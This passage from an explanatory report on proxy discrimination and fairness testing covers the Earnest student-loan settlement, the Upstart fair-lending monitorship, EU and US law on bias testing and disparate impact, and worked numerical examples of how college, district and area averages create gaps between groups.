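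Inferring the missing attribute does not clearly get around this. *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024) argues that the word "revealing" in Article 9 covers ordinary data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact, and that the Court of Justice reads it this broadly. On this reading, a surname or postcode becomes sensitive data once an auditor uses it to estimate ethnicity, as US auditors often do. The estimate is also sensitive data, even if it is wrong. Some scholars prefer a narrower reading, such as one limited to reliable inferences, because otherwise nearly all data might count as sensitive.

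As passed in 2024, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act loosened the restriction by letting providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, widened this exception. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), since 27 July 2026 the exception has covered all AI systems and models, whatever their risk level, and the organisations that use them as well as those that build them. The pending proposal to redefine personal data is also called the Digital Omnibus, but it is separate from this law.

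The European Commission had also wanted to relax the test from strict necessity to plain necessity. The EU's data protection bodies objected in January 2026, the National Law Review reported, and lawmakers kept the stricter wording. The exception is now in its own provision, Article 4a. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems apply later, from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Act therefore allows many organisations to test for ethnic bias before it requires them to.

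The exception probably would not have helped DUO. It applies to AI systems and models, and the first audit had found no AI in DUO's rule, so an agency that scores people with a hand-written table may still need some other legal permission. The exception also requires that using the data be strictly necessary. The auditors found a twofold gap in the scores and a sixfold gap in the checks without seeing any individual's origin. Where a statistics office can supply such group counts, an organisation may find it hard to argue that it strictly needs each person's ethnic origin, at least for a test of demographic parity.

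## Student loans scored with the default rate of the borrower's college

Earnest, a US company that makes and refinances student loans, scored applicants partly on how often other people from the same college had failed to repay. DUO's three inputs, by contrast, described the student whose address was in question. Earnest took the repayment figure from a public government table that had one row per college and no personal data, and combined it with much personal information about each applicant. The officials who later investigated the company did not allege that race was an input.

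### The cohort default rate

The US Department of Education publishes a cohort default rate for each college whose students take out federal loans. A cohort is everyone from the college who starts repaying those loans in the same fiscal year, and the rate is the share of the cohort that defaults within a fixed period, now about three years.

The department uses the rate to regulate colleges, which can lose access to federal student aid if too many of their borrowers default. The rate is less suited to scoring loan applicants because it includes dropouts, who tend to default more often than graduates. The rate also describes people who left the college several years before the department publishes it.

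Regulators had objected to this use of the rate long before the Earnest case. The U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, a review that several senators began in February 2020, describes these objections. In 2007 New York's attorney general criticised private lenders for considering an applicant's school and called the practice "educational redlining", a reference to redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, reported that students from racial and ethnic minorities were concentrated at colleges with higher default rates. It concluded that using the rate in lending "may have a disparate impact", since those students could pay more than equally creditworthy white students elsewhere. (The Senate review paraphrases this more strongly, as a finding that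 the practice "resulted in discrimination".) In 2014 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, took action against Sallie Mae Bank and Navient Solutions after finding that their use of the rate in pricing student loans violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

Earnest launched its refinancing loans the following year.

### Earnest's scorecard and the settlement

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes the refinancing score as a "scorecard model". People chose variables and weights that they expected to predict default. As with DUO's rule, no algorithm had learned the weights from data. The default rate of the applicant's college determined a subscore that counted towards the total, and applicants with higher totals got better interest rates. Earnest used colleges' default rates in this way until 13 September 2017.

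The office alleges that the subscore produced a disparate impact in both approvals and loan terms, with Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white ones. It published no figures for the gap, so nobody outside the investigation can calculate an adverse impact ratio. It also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Applicants had little chance of noticing the problem, because employees chose the reasons for a refusal from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational variables. An applicant whose college had lowered their score could therefore receive a letter giving some other reason.

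A later model may have prolonged the effect. In 2019 Earnest began making new student loans in addition to refinancing, and the office alleges that Earnest designed the model for the new loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate its refinancing decisions. If those decisions dated from the years when Earnest used the college default rate, dropping the rate would not have removed its influence, because other inputs, such as the type of degree, could stand in for it. The office does not specify which years' decisions Earnest used.

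The attorney general presented the settlement as a case about artificial intelligence when announcing it on 10 July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement defines an AI model as any algorithmic tool that Earnest uses for automated lending decisions, which is broad enough to cover a scorecard that people wrote by hand.

Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The company must test its models and automatic refusal rules for disparities every year, set up an internal team to oversee them, and report to the attorney general on its compliance. It may not use the cohort default rate or a school's rank as an input to any current or future model. The payment also settles other allegations, including that Earnest automatically refused non-citizens without a green card until June 2023, so the sum is a poor measure of the harm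 the college variable did.

Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law. It settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation, and no court weighed the evidence. In *Disparate Impact Lives*, Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025), lawyers who advise lenders, observe that the dispute over cohort default rates had faded in recent years because lenders had changed their practices.

### One mark for a whole college

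Suppose that 5 of every 100 borrowers from college X default, and 15 of every 100 from college Y. A lender that scores people by these rates cannot distinguish between borrowers from the same college, so it gives all 100 borrowers from Y the same score, including the 85 who will repay.

Most of the variation is within them. If X and Y have equally many borrowers, the overall default rate is 10%. The usual measure of spread for a yes-or-no outcome is its variance, p × (1 − p), which splits exactly into two parts:

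total = 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0900

within colleges = (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 2 = 0.0875

between colleges = 0.0900 − 0.0875 = 0.0025

College Y's default rate is three times College X's, but the difference between the colleges accounts for less than 3% of the total variance in default. That percentage understates how useful a college's default rate is, because even good predictors explain little of the variance of an uncommon event. The rate's AUC for distinguishing defaulters from repayers is 0.64, so it predicts default weakly but better than chance.

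The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern among group averages also holds among individuals. The sociologist William Robinson gave the standard example in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, yet immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the US. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

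College averages can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that borrowers with clean credit files default 3% of the time and those whose files show a missed payment default 23% of the time, whichever college they attended. Each college has 1,000 borrowers.

| | Clean file | Missed payment | Expected defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College X | 900 | 100 | 27 + 23 = 50 | 5% |
| College Y | 400 | 600 | 12 + 138 = 150 | 15% |

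The college rates are the same as before, but no borrower from Y has a 15% risk of default. The risk is 3% for 400 of them and 23% for the other 600.

A lender that knows only the college should still use 15% as its estimate for someone from Y, because the estimate will be right on average across Y's borrowers. An average is a sensible starting point for a person about whom little else is known, such as an 18-year-old with no credit history. The lender errs if it treats the 15% as a finding about the individual borrower, or if it keeps relying on it after getting better information.

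A college's default rate is also unreliable when the cohort is small. With 30 borrowers, one extra default raises the rate by more than three percentage points. If the true rate were 15%, the published rate would have a standard error of 6.5 points and could easily fall anywhere from 5% to 25%.

Whether this creates a gap between groups depends on which colleges their members attend. Suppose 700 members of group A attended X and 300 attended Y, while the numbers are reversed for group B. At each college, the two groups have the same mix of credit files. Group A then has 750 people with clean files and group B has 550, all with a 3% risk of default. Of these, 120 in group A (16%) and 280 in group B (51%) attended Y and are scored with its 15% default rate.

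The college rate also underestimates risk unequally. Borrowers with a missed payment who went to X are scored at 5%, although their real risk is 23%. They make up 28% of group A's borrowers with a missed payment but only 7% of group B's. A lender using the college rate would therefore be too harsh on low-risk borrowers more often in group B and too generous to high-risk borrowers more often in group A.

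### Whether the rate adds anything

Lenders have reasonable grounds for using a college's default rate. It is public and free, applicants cannot easily manipulate it, and it is plausibly related to repayment, since a college can affect what its graduates earn. But a refinancing lender, unlike the lender in the two-district example, has each applicant's full application, so the rate is useful only if it improves the prediction of default beyond what the rest of the application provides.

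A lender can check this with its past loans. It fits one model with individual data alone and another that includes the college rate as well:

log-odds of default = a + b × (individual data) + c × (cohort default rate)

It then compares the two models' predictions on loans that neither was trained on. If c is close to zero and including the rate doesn't improve the predictions, the rate adds no useful information. In the example, c is exactly zero because people with the same credit file default equally often whichever college they attended.

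A hand-weighted scorecard skips this step. Someone assigns points for the college, and those points stay in the score even if the college adds no information beyond the credit file. Suppose a scorecard awards 60 points for a clean file and 40 for having attended X, and the lender approves anyone with at least 80. Then only people who have a clean file and attended X get a loan. The table compares this scorecard with two simpler rules.

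| The lender approves | Group A approved | Group B approved | Adverse impact ratio | Default rate among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone from X | 70% | 30% | 0.43 | 5% |
| Everyone with a clean file | 75% | 55% | 0.73 | 3% |
| Only clean files from X (the scorecard) | 63% | 27% | 0.43 | 3% |

The lender gains nothing by adding the college's default rate to the credit file. Approved borrowers default 3% of the time either way, but the scorecard that includes the college rate rejects 400 equally safe people from Y, 280 of them in group B. The credit file alone is a less discriminatory alternative, which in US law means a model that serves the same business need with a smaller gap between groups. Some gap remains because, in this example, more members of group B have missed a payment, and removing the college rate does not settle whether that gap is acceptable.

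In real data, people from Y with clean files might default more often than people from X with clean files. Then c would be above zero, and the lender would have to choose between accuracy and a smaller gap. That seems most likely when applicants have short credit histories, and less likely in refinancing, where many applicants have finished their degrees, have jobs and have been repaying loans for some time. The lender also assigns the same college rate to Y's graduates and dropouts, so recording whether each applicant had graduated might explain part of whatever that rate still predicted.

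It is not publicly known whether the default rate of a borrower's college helped Earnest predict default. The attorney general's office alleges that the company had no firm procedure for checking whether the variables it chose would do so. The closest evidence in the Senate review is about a different variable, the applicant's college major. The review cites a 2017 study by the American Enterprise Institute. According to the study, using majors carries a high potential for legal risk, though a disparate impact may be harder to show statistically when credit reports already predict repayment well. But in that case a lender also has little reason to use the extra variable, which can change many decisions in a hand-weighted score without improving any of them.

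Other college-wide averages raise the same problem. The U.S. Senate review criticized Upstart, the lender whose model later came under an independent monitorship, for sorting colleges into eight groups by the average test scores of their incoming students. A college's average test score is no better than its default rate at showing whether a particular graduate pays bills on time.

### Disparate impact in US lending law

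The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which for almost fifty years recognised disparate impact as the "effects test". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reproduces the old commentary in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Under that commentary, a practice with a disparate impact could break the law unless it met a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met as well by a method with less disparate impact. The scorecard in the example would fail that test, because the credit file alone serves the lender better.

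In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July, applied that policy to lending. It removed the effects test from Regulation B, which now states that the Act does not provide for one. A neutral criterion can still be unlawful if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic. Massachusetts did not allege that Earnest chose the college default rate with that intention, so a lender that did the same thing today would probably face little risk of CFPB action.

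The bureau's main argument is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't refer to the effects of an action. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that do, but it has never ruled on whether this Act allows them. The bureau also fears that the threat of liability pushes lenders to consider race when they design their policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments came from individuals, and a majority of commenters opposed the change. Opponents had a strong historical argument, because when Congress extended the Act to race in 1976, a Senate report stated that courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The bureau acknowledges that report but gives more weight to the text. NCLC replies that the text itself supports the effects test, because the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, and the Supreme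 Court considered similar words when it first recognised disparate impact in employment.

One industry commenter told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to identify policies that keep them from making good loans. Lenders do have this incentive, since the scorecard in the example loses 400 safe borrowers, but the lender could never find those borrowers in its loan book. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the federal audit office, the bureau stated that some consumers may gain from lower prices or faster applications, while others may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

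Courts do not have to accept the bureau's reading, because in 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that judges, not agencies, have the last word on what a statute means. Two lawsuits ask them to reject the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the judge, Beryl Howell, to suspend the rule, so it applies while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that the final written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually and says the conservative majority may well side with the bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the second lawsuit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).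 NCLC is one of the organisations representing them.

An appeals court has already ruled in another case, but it apparently did not settle whether the Act authorises disparate-impact claims at all. In February 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the Fifth Circuit to hold that it does not. On 4 August the court upheld a judgment for the defendants on such a claim. The summary in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026) mentions no ruling on the broader question, and the Chamber would presumably have reported one.

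Mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot overturn the 2015 Supreme Court decision that upheld such claims. Ordinary student loans are unrelated to housing, so state law matters most for applicants like Earnest's. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

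States can also enforce some federal laws themselves, as Gray and colleagues point out. Massachusetts alleged that each use of the college default rate violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and separately that discriminating by race in this way was an unfair practice under the state's own consumer protection law. If the courts accept the CFPB's reading of the Act, the first argument will fail in future cases. The second argument does not depend on that reading, and neither does the ban that Earnest accepted, which names the cohort default rate and applies whether or not anyone can prove a disparate impact.

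## An audited lending model with no close proxies and unequal approvals

Upstart is one of the few lending companies that have let outsiders test a working credit model and publish the results. Banks offer consumer loans through its platform. Unlike Earnest's scorecard, Upstart's model learned from the records of past borrowers. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students, which Upstart disputed. That December the company, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

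Upstart made two changes to its model before the testing began. It stopped grouping colleges by average test scores, which senators had criticised, and grouped them by their graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the income figures of colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group. For example, graduates of those colleges might earn $40,000 on average and graduates of all others $50,000. The model would then treat a college in the first set whose graduates earn $44,000 like one in the second set whose graduates earn $55,000, because both are 10% above the average for their set. The monitor tested only the changed model, so its results do not show what effect the changes had.

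The model did not use any applicant's race, sex or other protected attribute, although the adjustment did use the racial make-up of colleges. It predicted the chance that a borrower would default or repay early from other personal data, including credit files, third-party credit scores, education level and year of graduation. Upstart's software turned these predictions into an interest rate and refused anyone whose rate was above every eligible lender's maximum. The lower these maximums are, the more a disparity appears as refusals rather than as higher interest rates.

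### Testing for proxies and testing for gaps

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes two tests that the monitor ran. The first was for close proxies, which the monitor defines as inputs whose predictive value comes solely or largely from their correlation with a protected attribute. Using a close proxy is generally disparate treatment.

The monitor looked for close proxies for race by training new models to predict each borrower's race or ethnicity from all of Upstart's inputs. The race and ethnicity labels were themselves estimates based on surname and address. The monitor scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random guessing in proportion to group size scored 0.434, a simple linear model scored 0.495, and a random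 forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.480. The monitor then measured how well each input separated the groups by itself. Every input scored below 0.1 on a scale where 0.3 is a common threshold for concern.

Age was different. Random guessing at who was 62 or older scored 0.062, while the linear model scored 0.557. Several inputs, including year of graduation, exceeded the 0.3 threshold. The monitor therefore retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without those inputs. If everyone in the data is 62 or older, an input cannot improve predictions by revealing who is old, so any improvement must have another source. Removing the inputs made a small but statistically significant difference in at least one group, and the monitor concluded that they were not solely proxies for age. The result is weaker evidence that they were not *largely* proxies,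 since even a tiny contribution can be statistically significant in a big dataset. Upstart agreed to limit the riskier inputs by treating all values beyond a certain point as the same.

The monitor acknowledged that it could not rule out complex proxies, because it could not test the combinations of inputs that Upstart's model formed during training. The random forest's low score is some reassurance, because the forest could also combine inputs, but a model trained to predict repayment may combine them differently.

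The second test measured gaps in outcomes. The monitor treated a gap in approvals as serious if it was statistically significant and the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90. For interest rates, it divided the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation and used a threshold of 0.30. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb of 0.80 for the adverse impact ratio. The monitor chose a stricter figure partly because a credit model is easier to adjust and test than a hiring procedure.

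Having a threshold also makes some improvements easier to accept. Suppose a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers that for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a threshold, the slight loss for women might rule out the model.

The ratio of Black to non-Hispanic white applicants' approval rates was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021. It was still below 0.90 in early 2022, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022). The public reports do not give the exact figure. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90, and no gap in interest rates exceeded 0.30. The monitor did not control for credit scores or other accepted criteria in these comparisons, because such controls can hide a gap, just as comparing applicants within a district can.

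A lender can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose the credit scores of groups A and B follow bell curves of the same width, with B's average a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The AUC for guessing someone's group from the score is

Φ(0.25 / √2) ≈ 0.57

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is barely better than a coin toss. The effect on approvals depends on how selective the lender is.

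| Group A approved | Group B approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 14% | 0.69 |

If interest rates followed the scores directly, the gap in rates would be about 0.25, which would pass because it is below the 0.30 threshold. Small differences spread over many inputs can add up to a gap like this, and searching for one suspicious input will not find it.

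### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Under the disparate-impact standard that the monitor applied, a ratio below 0.90 alone did not mean that Upstart had broken the law. The monitor then had to ask whether another model could meet the same business need with a smaller gap. The CFPB has since dropped this standard.

Relman Colfax, the monitor, trained many versions of the model, leaving out different combinations of inputs and varying the training settings. For each version it recorded the prediction error, using Upstart's confidential measure, and the gaps between groups. It would not recommend a version that pushed another group's approval ratio below 0.90, made an existing serious gap worse, or predicted risk much less accurately for some groups. Most versions either had far too much error or did not improve the approval ratios. It examined two of the others closely.

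| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so it would have gained directly from either alternative model, while the lenders and investors who supply the money would have lost. But the profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, so they count every disagreement with it as the alternative model's mistake. The monitor knew this assumption was false, since in one check all three models predicted more defaults than occurred. When the monitor judged the models only on predicting default, not early repayment, Model 2 did as well as the existing model.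 With Model 4, lenders would have refused fewer people who would repay, but lent to more people who would default.

These figures exclude people Upstart had refused, so neither the existing model nor the alternatives could learn from safe borrowers whom earlier versions had rejected.

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart run the same search on its current model and on later updates.

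### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much less accurate an alternative model could be and still meet the business need. The monitor based its answer on the uncertainty in the existing model's estimated error. Upstart estimates a model's error by splitting past loans into parts and testing on each part after training on the others. With five parts, the average error had a standard error of 10 points, so the average on a different sample of similar loans would fall within 10 points of the first result about 68% of the time. The monitor proposed accepting any less discriminatory model whose average error was no more than 10 points higher. It argued that Upstart had already accepted performance in that range when it deployed its model.

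An experiment gave this some support. The monitor trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better on two of five subsets. But the monitor had used later data to choose which inputs to remove, so the alternative may have had an unfair advantage.

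Upstart preferred to test both models on the same loans and measure the difference directly, making at least 15 such comparisons. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the company argued that the monitor's method was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. Some banks might tolerate a loss of accuracy, but Upstart depends on outside lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to it.

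On the statistics, Upstart has a good point. Some samples of loans are harder to predict than others, and a hard sample raises both models' errors together. Suppose each model's average error has a standard error of 10 points and the two averages have a correlation of 0.98 across samples. The standard error of the difference is then

√(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.98 × 10 × 10) = 2 points

A difference of 4.8 points would be 2.4 standard errors and very probably real, even though it falls well inside the monitor's range. The range also depends on the amount of testing, which should not affect how much accuracy a business can give up. The monitor calculated that using 15 parts instead of five would shrink the range to about 5 points, which would only just include Model 2.

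But a real difference can be too small to matter, and Upstart's rule doesn't allow for that. Upstart had optimised the existing model for this measure of error, so a less discriminatory model will usually score at least slightly worse. The monitor warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, and that even elaborate testing then risks becoming "window-dressing". Some lenders accept a loss of up to 5% on their chosen measure of accuracy. Upstart typically requires a gain of at least 1 point before it replaces a model, which suggests it considers smaller differences unimportant, but that hardly shows it should accept a difference of 4.8 points. It would probably have been better to agree on an acceptable financial loss before anyone knew how the alternatives performed.

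The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 without an agreement on this point. Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and the conditions that protect other groups. It said its stricter rule could still reduce gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. Citing the cost, Upstart planned to use a threshold of 0.80 for a new, supposedly more effective method of searching for alternatives. The monitor recommended raising this threshold to 0.90 if the new method worked.

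### What makes an input a proxy

Whether Upstart's model had no close proxies depends on how "proxy" is defined. Michael Tschantz, in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), surveyed the definitions in use and found that some depend on statistical association, others on causal effect or intention. The two-district lender, whose only input is the district's past default rate, shows how much the choice of definition matters.

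If a proxy is any input that correlates strongly with a protected attribute, then district is a proxy, because it identifies an applicant's group correctly four times out of five. This definition is easy to apply and needs no repayment data, but it is broad. Credit scores differ between racial groups, and so do the zip codes in Hellman's example, which also reflect wealth and income. The definition even covers inputs that the model ignores.

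The monitor's definition is narrower because it requires an input's predictive value to come solely or largely from its correlation with group membership. District does not qualify. Within group A, 10% of borrowers in North default and 20% in South, so district predicts default even among members of the same group. An auditor using this test would find no close proxy in a model with an adverse impact ratio of 0.25. In a 2020 law review article, Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed a somewhat broader definition, under which an input's usefulness need only come partly from its link to the protected group. District would still not qualify, since group membership adds nothing to the prediction once the lender knows the district. Sharma objects that definitions based on predictive value make the answer depend on which outcome is being predicted. The same input could be a proxy in a model of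 default but not in a model of early repayment.

*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Samuel Yeom, Anupam Datta and Matt Fredrikson (2018), defines a proxy as any part of a model that correlates closely with the protected attribute and has a causal influence on the output. District meets both conditions, while an unused input fails the second. The part can be a weighted combination of several inputs, and the monitor could not test for proxies of this kind in Upstart's more complicated model. Like the first definition, this one covers inputs that predict repayment for good reasons, so the paper allows an exception for business necessity.

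### A test for local proxies

Sharma's test, published in November 2026, applies the correlation approach to one part of an input's range at a time. Sharma works at Upstart, which funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods. The paper does not say whether Upstart uses the methods.

The test divides an input's values into regions, such as ten equal-sized bands of income, and finds the share of people in each region who belong to the group in question. The input is a proxy if the share in any region reaches a threshold T. To set T, Sharma starts from Bayes' rule:

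odds of membership in the region = B × odds of membership overall

Here B is the share of the group's members who fall in the region divided by the share of everyone else who does. If π is the group's share of the whole population, then the odds of membership overall are π / (1 − π). Converting the odds in the region back to a share gives

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

The lender chooses B once and calculates a separate T for each group. The table compares this method with the fixed 95% cut-off that Sharma rejects.

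| Group's share of the population | Evidence B that a fixed 95% cut-off demands | Threshold T if B is always 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 20% | 76 | 82.6% |
| 3% | about 614 | 37% |

With B held at 19, a region counts against the input once 37% of the people in it belong to the 3% group.

Sharma tested the method on artificial data in which a fifth of people belonged to the group. In one case, the group was concentrated in a narrow band of the input's values. When the link was strongest, group members made up an estimated 91% of people in the most revealing region, but the input's overall AUC was 0.52, close to chance. On the Adult income data, the method also gave more sensible results than mutual information, a common overall measure of association. Mutual information linked Asian-Pacific Islander more strongly to "United States" as a country of birth than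 to China, India or Vietnam, while Sharma's test flagged the three Asian countries.

If an input is divided into very small regions, some will contain mostly one group by chance, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the raw share. Estimated race causes the opposite error. If an estimate gives true members a 90% probability of membership and everyone else 10%, a region that is 95% one group will appear to be 86%, so the threshold must be lowered to match.

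Sharma proposes adjusting an input that fails the test rather than deleting it, as a lender normally would. A second model uses the applicant's other data to correct the input, and is trained so that no region of the corrected values concentrates the group. Developers need the protected attribute to train this second model but not to use it. In census data from California, low education was a weak proxy for belonging to "some other race", with a B of about 3. Deleting education lowered the AUC of a model of income from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjusted version of education reduced the group's share in the most revealing region from 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. Adding random noise until the share fell to about 20% removed the input's entire benefit.

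The experiments measured accuracy and how much an input reveals, but not approval rates, so they do not show whether the adjustment would narrow a gap like Upstart's. The method also examines one input at a time, and Sharma relies on tests for disparate impact to deal with complex proxies. Whether an input counts as a proxy also depends on the limit the lender sets for B. In the two-district example, B is 4 for an address in North, so district is a proxy if the limit is 3 and passes if it is 19, although the approval gap is 60 points in either case.

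### What unawareness achieves

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, argue that unawareness, or leaving out the protected attribute, can reduce discrimination even when proxies remain, often with almost no loss of accuracy. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which is called model multiplicity. If they differ in how they treat groups, a developer can choose a fairer one with little loss of accuracy, and unawareness is a simple way to find one.

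Part of their explanation concerns logistic regression, a common method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. If group membership is an input, every member of the lower-scoring group gets the same deduction from the total. A deduction that lowers a probability from 95% to 90% also lowers one from 68% to 50%. The deduction therefore changes probabilities most near 50%, the usual cut-off, where it can change the decision. As a result, the gap in decisions can be larger than the difference between the groups' base rates.

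Höltgen and Oliver predicted from education and sex alone whether people in New York earned at least $50,000. The model selected 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. Women needed a master's degree to be selected, but men needed only an associate's degree. Without sex as an input, the model selected 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women, and its accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 69.9%. The gap shrank from 26.5 points to 6, and it now favored women because a larger share of women than men had advanced degrees.

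The main experiment used two large US census datasets, on income and employment, and records of about 69,000 Swiss jobseekers. It compared logistic regressions and boosted decision trees trained with and without the protected attribute, which was sex or race in the US data and gender or citizenship in the Swiss data. All the other inputs stayed, including any proxies. Removing the protected attribute shrank the gap in selection rates by roughly 15% to 80%, while accuracy never fell by as much as 1% and sometimes rose.

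They also imitated an Austrian system designed to deny costly job training to people with the poorest prospects, which counted being a woman against an applicant. Boosted trees trained on the Swiss data placed 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the excluded group. When they left out gender, the figures were 6.1% and 4.5%, and the AUC fell only from 0.700 to 0.697.

This is good evidence against the assumption that a model must use every available attribute to be accurate. It does not show that an unaware model is fair, and Höltgen and Oliver do not claim it is. They compared each model only with a version that used the protected attribute, and measured only selection rates. Women were still more likely than men to miss out on job training. Upstart's model was also unaware, and its approval ratio for Black applicants remained below 0.90. Ceccon and colleagues trained models on the original labels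 without protected attributes, and these models had equal opportunity gaps of 0.17 between ethnic groups in the COMPAS data and 0.36 between married and unmarried people in the Adult data.

Leaving group membership out of a model can even widen a gap if the same input means different things in different groups. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. In group A, 100 people have short credit histories and 30% of them default. In group B, 400 people have short histories, perhaps because many arrived in the country recently, and only 8% of them default. Everyone else is a safe borrower. A model without group membership pools the 500 people with short histories, whose average default rate is 12.4%, so the lender refuses them all and approves 90% of group A and 60% of group B. If the model used group membership, the lender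 would approve all of group B and still 90% of group A. In the US, using such a model would generally be disparate treatment if the groups were racial, so a lender would have to look for a permissible input, such as rent payments, that distinguishes the safe borrowers.

Results on removing proxies are also mixed. Ceccon and colleagues found that deleting strong proxies weakened the effect of false labels, but those inputs may be valuable predictors, as education was in Sharma's data. The monitor judges each combination of inputs by its effect on both approvals and prediction error, rather than ranking inputs by their link to race. In the college example, that kind of search would drop the college default rate from the scorecard and keep the credit file.

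## Insurance priced by area, and audits that estimate race

Car insurers generally charge the same driver with the same car more in some areas than in others. They don't need to know anyone's ethnic origin to do this, and British insurers told their regulator that they do not collect it. The area part of the price is an aggregate feature, like the default rate of a borrower's college. The insurer combines it with personal data such as age, car and driving record.

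### From claims to a price

An insurer starts with the claims it has paid over several years. For each area, it divides the total by the number of insured cars there to get a cost per car. (A home insurer does much the same with claims for theft, fire and flooding.) A statistical model then separates the effect of the area from other factors, so that an area with many young drivers does not get a high figure for something the insurer already charges for. The insurer usually blends the unstable averages of small areas with those of a wider region. Dividing an area's cost by the overall average gives its area factor, and a typical formula is

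price = base cost × area factor × driver factor × car factor + expenses and profit

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers in North district and 1,000 in South. As with the two-district lender, group A has 800 members in North and 200 in South, and group B has the reverse. The drivers and cars otherwise look alike. Claims cost $330 per driver in North and $420 in South, or $375 overall, so the area factors are 0.88 and 1.12. Leaving out expenses and profit, the average premiums are

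group A: 0.8 × $330 + 0.2 × $420 = $348

group B: 0.2 × $330 + 0.8 × $420 = $402

Group B pays $54 more, or 16%. This gap is the $90 difference between the districts multiplied by 0.6, the degree to which the groups live apart. It would disappear if both groups lived in the same places. A price based on cost does not magnify the difference in risk, as the lender's cut-off does.

### Premium gaps in Illinois, Washington and England

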